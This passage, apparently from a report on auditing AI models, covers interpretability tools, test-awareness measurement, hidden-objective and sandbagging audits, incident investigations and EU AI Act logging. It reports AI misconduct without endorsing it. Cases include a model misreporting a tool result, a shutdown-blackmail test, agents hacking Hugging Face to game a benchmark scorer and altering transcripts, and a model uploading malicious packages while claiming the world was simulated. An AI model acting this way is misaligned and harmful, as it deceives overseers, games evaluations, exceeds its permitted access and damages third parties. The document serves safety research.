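The third step is a good check against confabulation, because an NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would also have mentioned the wrong ones. The fifth step is a better check, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA was right about the model's internal states. The link between those examples and the Russian replies is less certain, but removing the examples and retraining the model would test it directly.

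Opus 4.6 would calculate that the answer to a maths question was 24, write 48, identify the mistake and write 48 again. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised questions paired with wrong answers, and the NLA's explanations helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

### A rigged tool and an unstated suspicion

The case of the rigged code tool began when automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In this case, the model ignored a wrong result without mentioning it. In its prompt, the model was told to report results accurately and that the user could not see the tool's output, so the transcript looked like evidence of deception. The NLA and the attribution graph pointed to a more innocent explanation, although the model had still misreported a result.

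It is harder to check whether a model suspects a test without saying so, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer without mentioning a test, but the NLA's explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

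To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the model as aware of the test if a second model classified any of the 50 explanations as referring to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the second model's 97 per cent of the time.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, its outputs never mentioned suspicion. Anthropic reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In real conversations on Claude.ai, the rate was below 1 per cent.

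A rule that needs only one positive explanation out of 50 is sensitive to small errors. If one explanation in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, the rule would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9 per cent

of transcripts, assuming independent errors. The researchers measured a similar background rate in transcripts of real coding work, where the rule flagged 2 out of 50. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

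They then tried to change the model's suspicion to see whether the measurement changed too. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of tests moved the measurement in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have been describing the added vector. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic avoids that problem. On all 11 evaluations where they tried this, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

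The measurement can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. The model expressed its suspicion in a short part of a very long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens mostly missed it. Even tokens right beside the statement had explanations that did not mention a test. The researchers therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

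### Success rates on planted behaviours

These are case studies, and nobody knows what else there was to find in Opus 4.6. Researchers measure how well auditors do by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and seeing who finds it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an early exercise of this kind at Anthropic. Four teams examined a model with a concealed goal, and three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

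Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of the same task to an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The target had learned to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the target knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models.

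Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly helped, but agents with one still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

They also had an advantage that a real auditor might not have. The researchers placed the NLA just below the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Access to the right data could also make the NLA unnecessary. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented study, often found it almost immediately.

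Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of targets in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

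| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The opening words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from a general set of automated tests | 30.9% |
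| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Only the tool in the last row uses the model's internal states, and it made the agent worse. On the easiest targets, however, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. These targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. Activation oracles were among the most useful of these tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders hardly helped. The benchmark did not include NLAs.

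Part of the problem was the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use the good evidence a tool could produce, because it rarely called the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The lens, autoencoder and oracle tools also took their activations from 50 general prompts, and a secret loyalty that affects only conversations about geopolitics may not have been active in any of them.

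Internal tools look better in the Haiku exercise than in AuditBench, possibly because the two test different things. AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find out what a model does, and varied prompting can bring that behaviour out. In the Haiku exercise, the agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The NLA helped with that, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

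Auditors did worse when other people were trying to mislead them. The UK's AI Security Institute ran an exercise on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify those. In the first stage, linear probes were much more promising than prompting. The first team then gave the models distracting behaviours that set off false alarms, and the auditors lost confidence in the probes.

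Jordan and Joseph, two of the researchers, report that the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly with probes and output-based methods, and two once they could also train the models further. Five models are too few to show that the extra access helped, but the exercise shows that a probe that works in one round can fail in the next.

### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark in which many tasks were impossible. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

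Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relies mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. To check for gaps, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages back to their senders, and concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

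A more unusual fault in the record was that the agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7 per cent. Their reasoning indicated that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Every alteration that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but the researchers could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

The investigators also had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI told them that this research model was no longer available even to its own staff. They therefore could not prompt it to explain a decision, rerun a step with different evidence, or replay the transcripts to recover the activations. They could read an agent's stated reasons but could not test whether those reasons had affected what it did.

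The investigators also could not read everything themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR (2026) took no payment for the work. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did the other 5 per cent of the attackers. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

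Activations would have helped with motive but not with the altered transcripts. Activations come from the text a model processes, so they can't show whether that text accurately describes what happened on a server. For that, an investigator needs a record that the agents did not produce. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a record, a log of more than 17,000 events that the company used to reconstruct the attack, again with the help of AI agents.

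### Anthropic's inquiries into its own incidents

Anthropic could still run the models involved in its own incidents. In four cases, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity exercises attacked real systems. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

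Anthropic first reported on three of the incidents on 30 July. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation, and the company accepted this as an explanation of their behaviour. In a later, much longer assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

The new assessment tested Mythos 5's stated belief in several ways:

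- **Evidence out of context.** The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result by itself. The copies took 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent of its actions.
- **Follow-up questions.** They paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged this 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when told that its answer was private.
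- **Edited reruns.** Just before the model committed itself to the malicious upload, they added signs that the internet was real. The model became far more likely to write that the target might be real (88 per cent, up from about 11), but continued to act outside its exercise about 45 per cent of the time either way. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the planned upload every time, although in 22 per cent of reruns the model looked for a simulated place to put the package.
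- **Internal states.** They looked for signs of doubt in the activations while the model was writing that everything was simulated.

The last of these tests used two methods, the template lens and an NLA. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in a matched set of other sentences. The model's reasoning referred to a simulation in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19 per cent) the NLA's explanations indicated that the environment was real.

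Anthropic calls these results inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive of hidden doubt. The 19 per cent is particularly hard to interpret without knowing how often the same NLA would describe a simulated environment as real. Mythos 5 was also reading real web pages, so an explanation that mentioned a "real" checkout page may have been describing the page rather than the model's opinion of it.

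The researchers had a similar problem with the model's answers to follow-up questions. In 4 per cent of the answers that called its actions harmless, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the explanations may just have described that text. A second incident, involving an unreleased research model, allowed a better comparison. The researchers found the same pattern in 10 of 210 answers in which the model continued its task, but no reliable sign of it when the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

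Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a biased way. It based this mostly on rerunning and questioning the model, and the activations added a little support. The researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most because they have the most experience with them. However, the written reasoning had misled one of the company's monitors into concluding that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

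Finding the incidents required a large store of text. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth case. A later search covered 481 million, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for closer review. Storing activations for that many transcripts would be impractical, so the remaining option is replay. At 1.31 MB per token, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B, the activations for 481 million transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would take up about 6 million terabytes.

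### Who gets access

Anthropic's staff could use the company's models, activations and training data in these audits. Outsiders usually get less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. For an earlier review, METR (2026) received an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, along with other materials. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a company's argument is coherent, but they depend on the company for the measurements.

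Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the four cybersecurity incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended.

Companies restrict what outsiders can see and publish, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted evidence, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check it. Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of Jurkovic and colleagues' review or block its publication,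 but did neither. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

Activations raise particular privacy concerns because methods such as AVPO can reconstruct much of a text from them. A stored activation may therefore be as sensitive as the conversation it came from, and if an operator deletes a conversation but keeps its activations, much of the text can still be recovered. When Anthropic measured test awareness on ordinary Claude.ai traffic, it used conversations from people who had agreed to let it train on their data. An outside auditor would need some similar basis for reading users' records.

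Security is another good reason for auditors to work on the company's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did, because someone could steal any additional copy of a model's weights. Publishing a probe may also help someone train a model to evade it.

One compromise is for the auditor to choose the tests and the company to run them on its own machines, returning only the results. The auditor then has to trust that the company ran the right tests on the right model. Fingerprints and proofs of inference could provide some assurance of that, within the limits described earlier.

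### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applications. A general chatbot usually isn't in this category. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the lender would be the deployer and might have bought the system from someone else.

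| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that help the deployer interpret the output and, where relevant, collect, store and interpret the logs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
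| 86 | Deployer | Give an affected person, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

None of these articles requires anyone to keep activations. Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. It gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Software can record all of this without access to the model's internal states.

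A provider could choose to log more. For example, an alarm from a probe would fit in an event log because it happens at a particular time and may indicate a risk. The Act lets the provider decide whether to also save the activation that triggered the alarm.

The logs also do not have to be complete enough for replay. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but it does not list model weights. The nearest thing to a duty to preserve the model is in Article 73, on serious incidents. A provider investigating such an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That would help an investigator who arrives soon after an incident, but not an applicant who complains about a refusal from a version the provider retired months ago.

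Article 86 comes closest to addressing the question in the loan example, because it gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but it does not specify how to establish that the explanation is true. A lender might offer what ISO/IEC calls a justification without knowing whether it was the model's actual reason. The lender could rerun the application with a different postcode but may be unable to intervene on the model's internal states, because Article 13 entitles it to instructions, not to weights or activations.

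Public authorities can demand more than customers can. Article 21 lets them request the logs that a provider controls. Article 74 lets them obtain a high-risk system's source code if other ways of checking its compliance have proved insufficient, but neither article mentions activations.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so its starting date is less clear, but it depends on the same high-risk classification.

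### Logging standards

The Act leaves most of the technical detail of logging to standards. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging that circulated as a draft in 2025, sets out what a logging system should be able to do and how to structure the information it records. It too covers events, and it has no general requirement to store activations.

IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including robots and self-driving vehicles. The levels run from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For investigators, the more demanding levels cover a system's decisions and the reasons for them as well as its inputs and outputs. Engineers could have met such a requirement for MYCIN by logging its rules, but a language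 model has no equivalent rules to log, and the standard does not specify activations as a substitute.

An operator could therefore follow the Act and both standards and still be unable to recover the internal states behind a disputed answer. To avoid this, it would have to keep everything a replay needs for as long as someone might challenge the answer.
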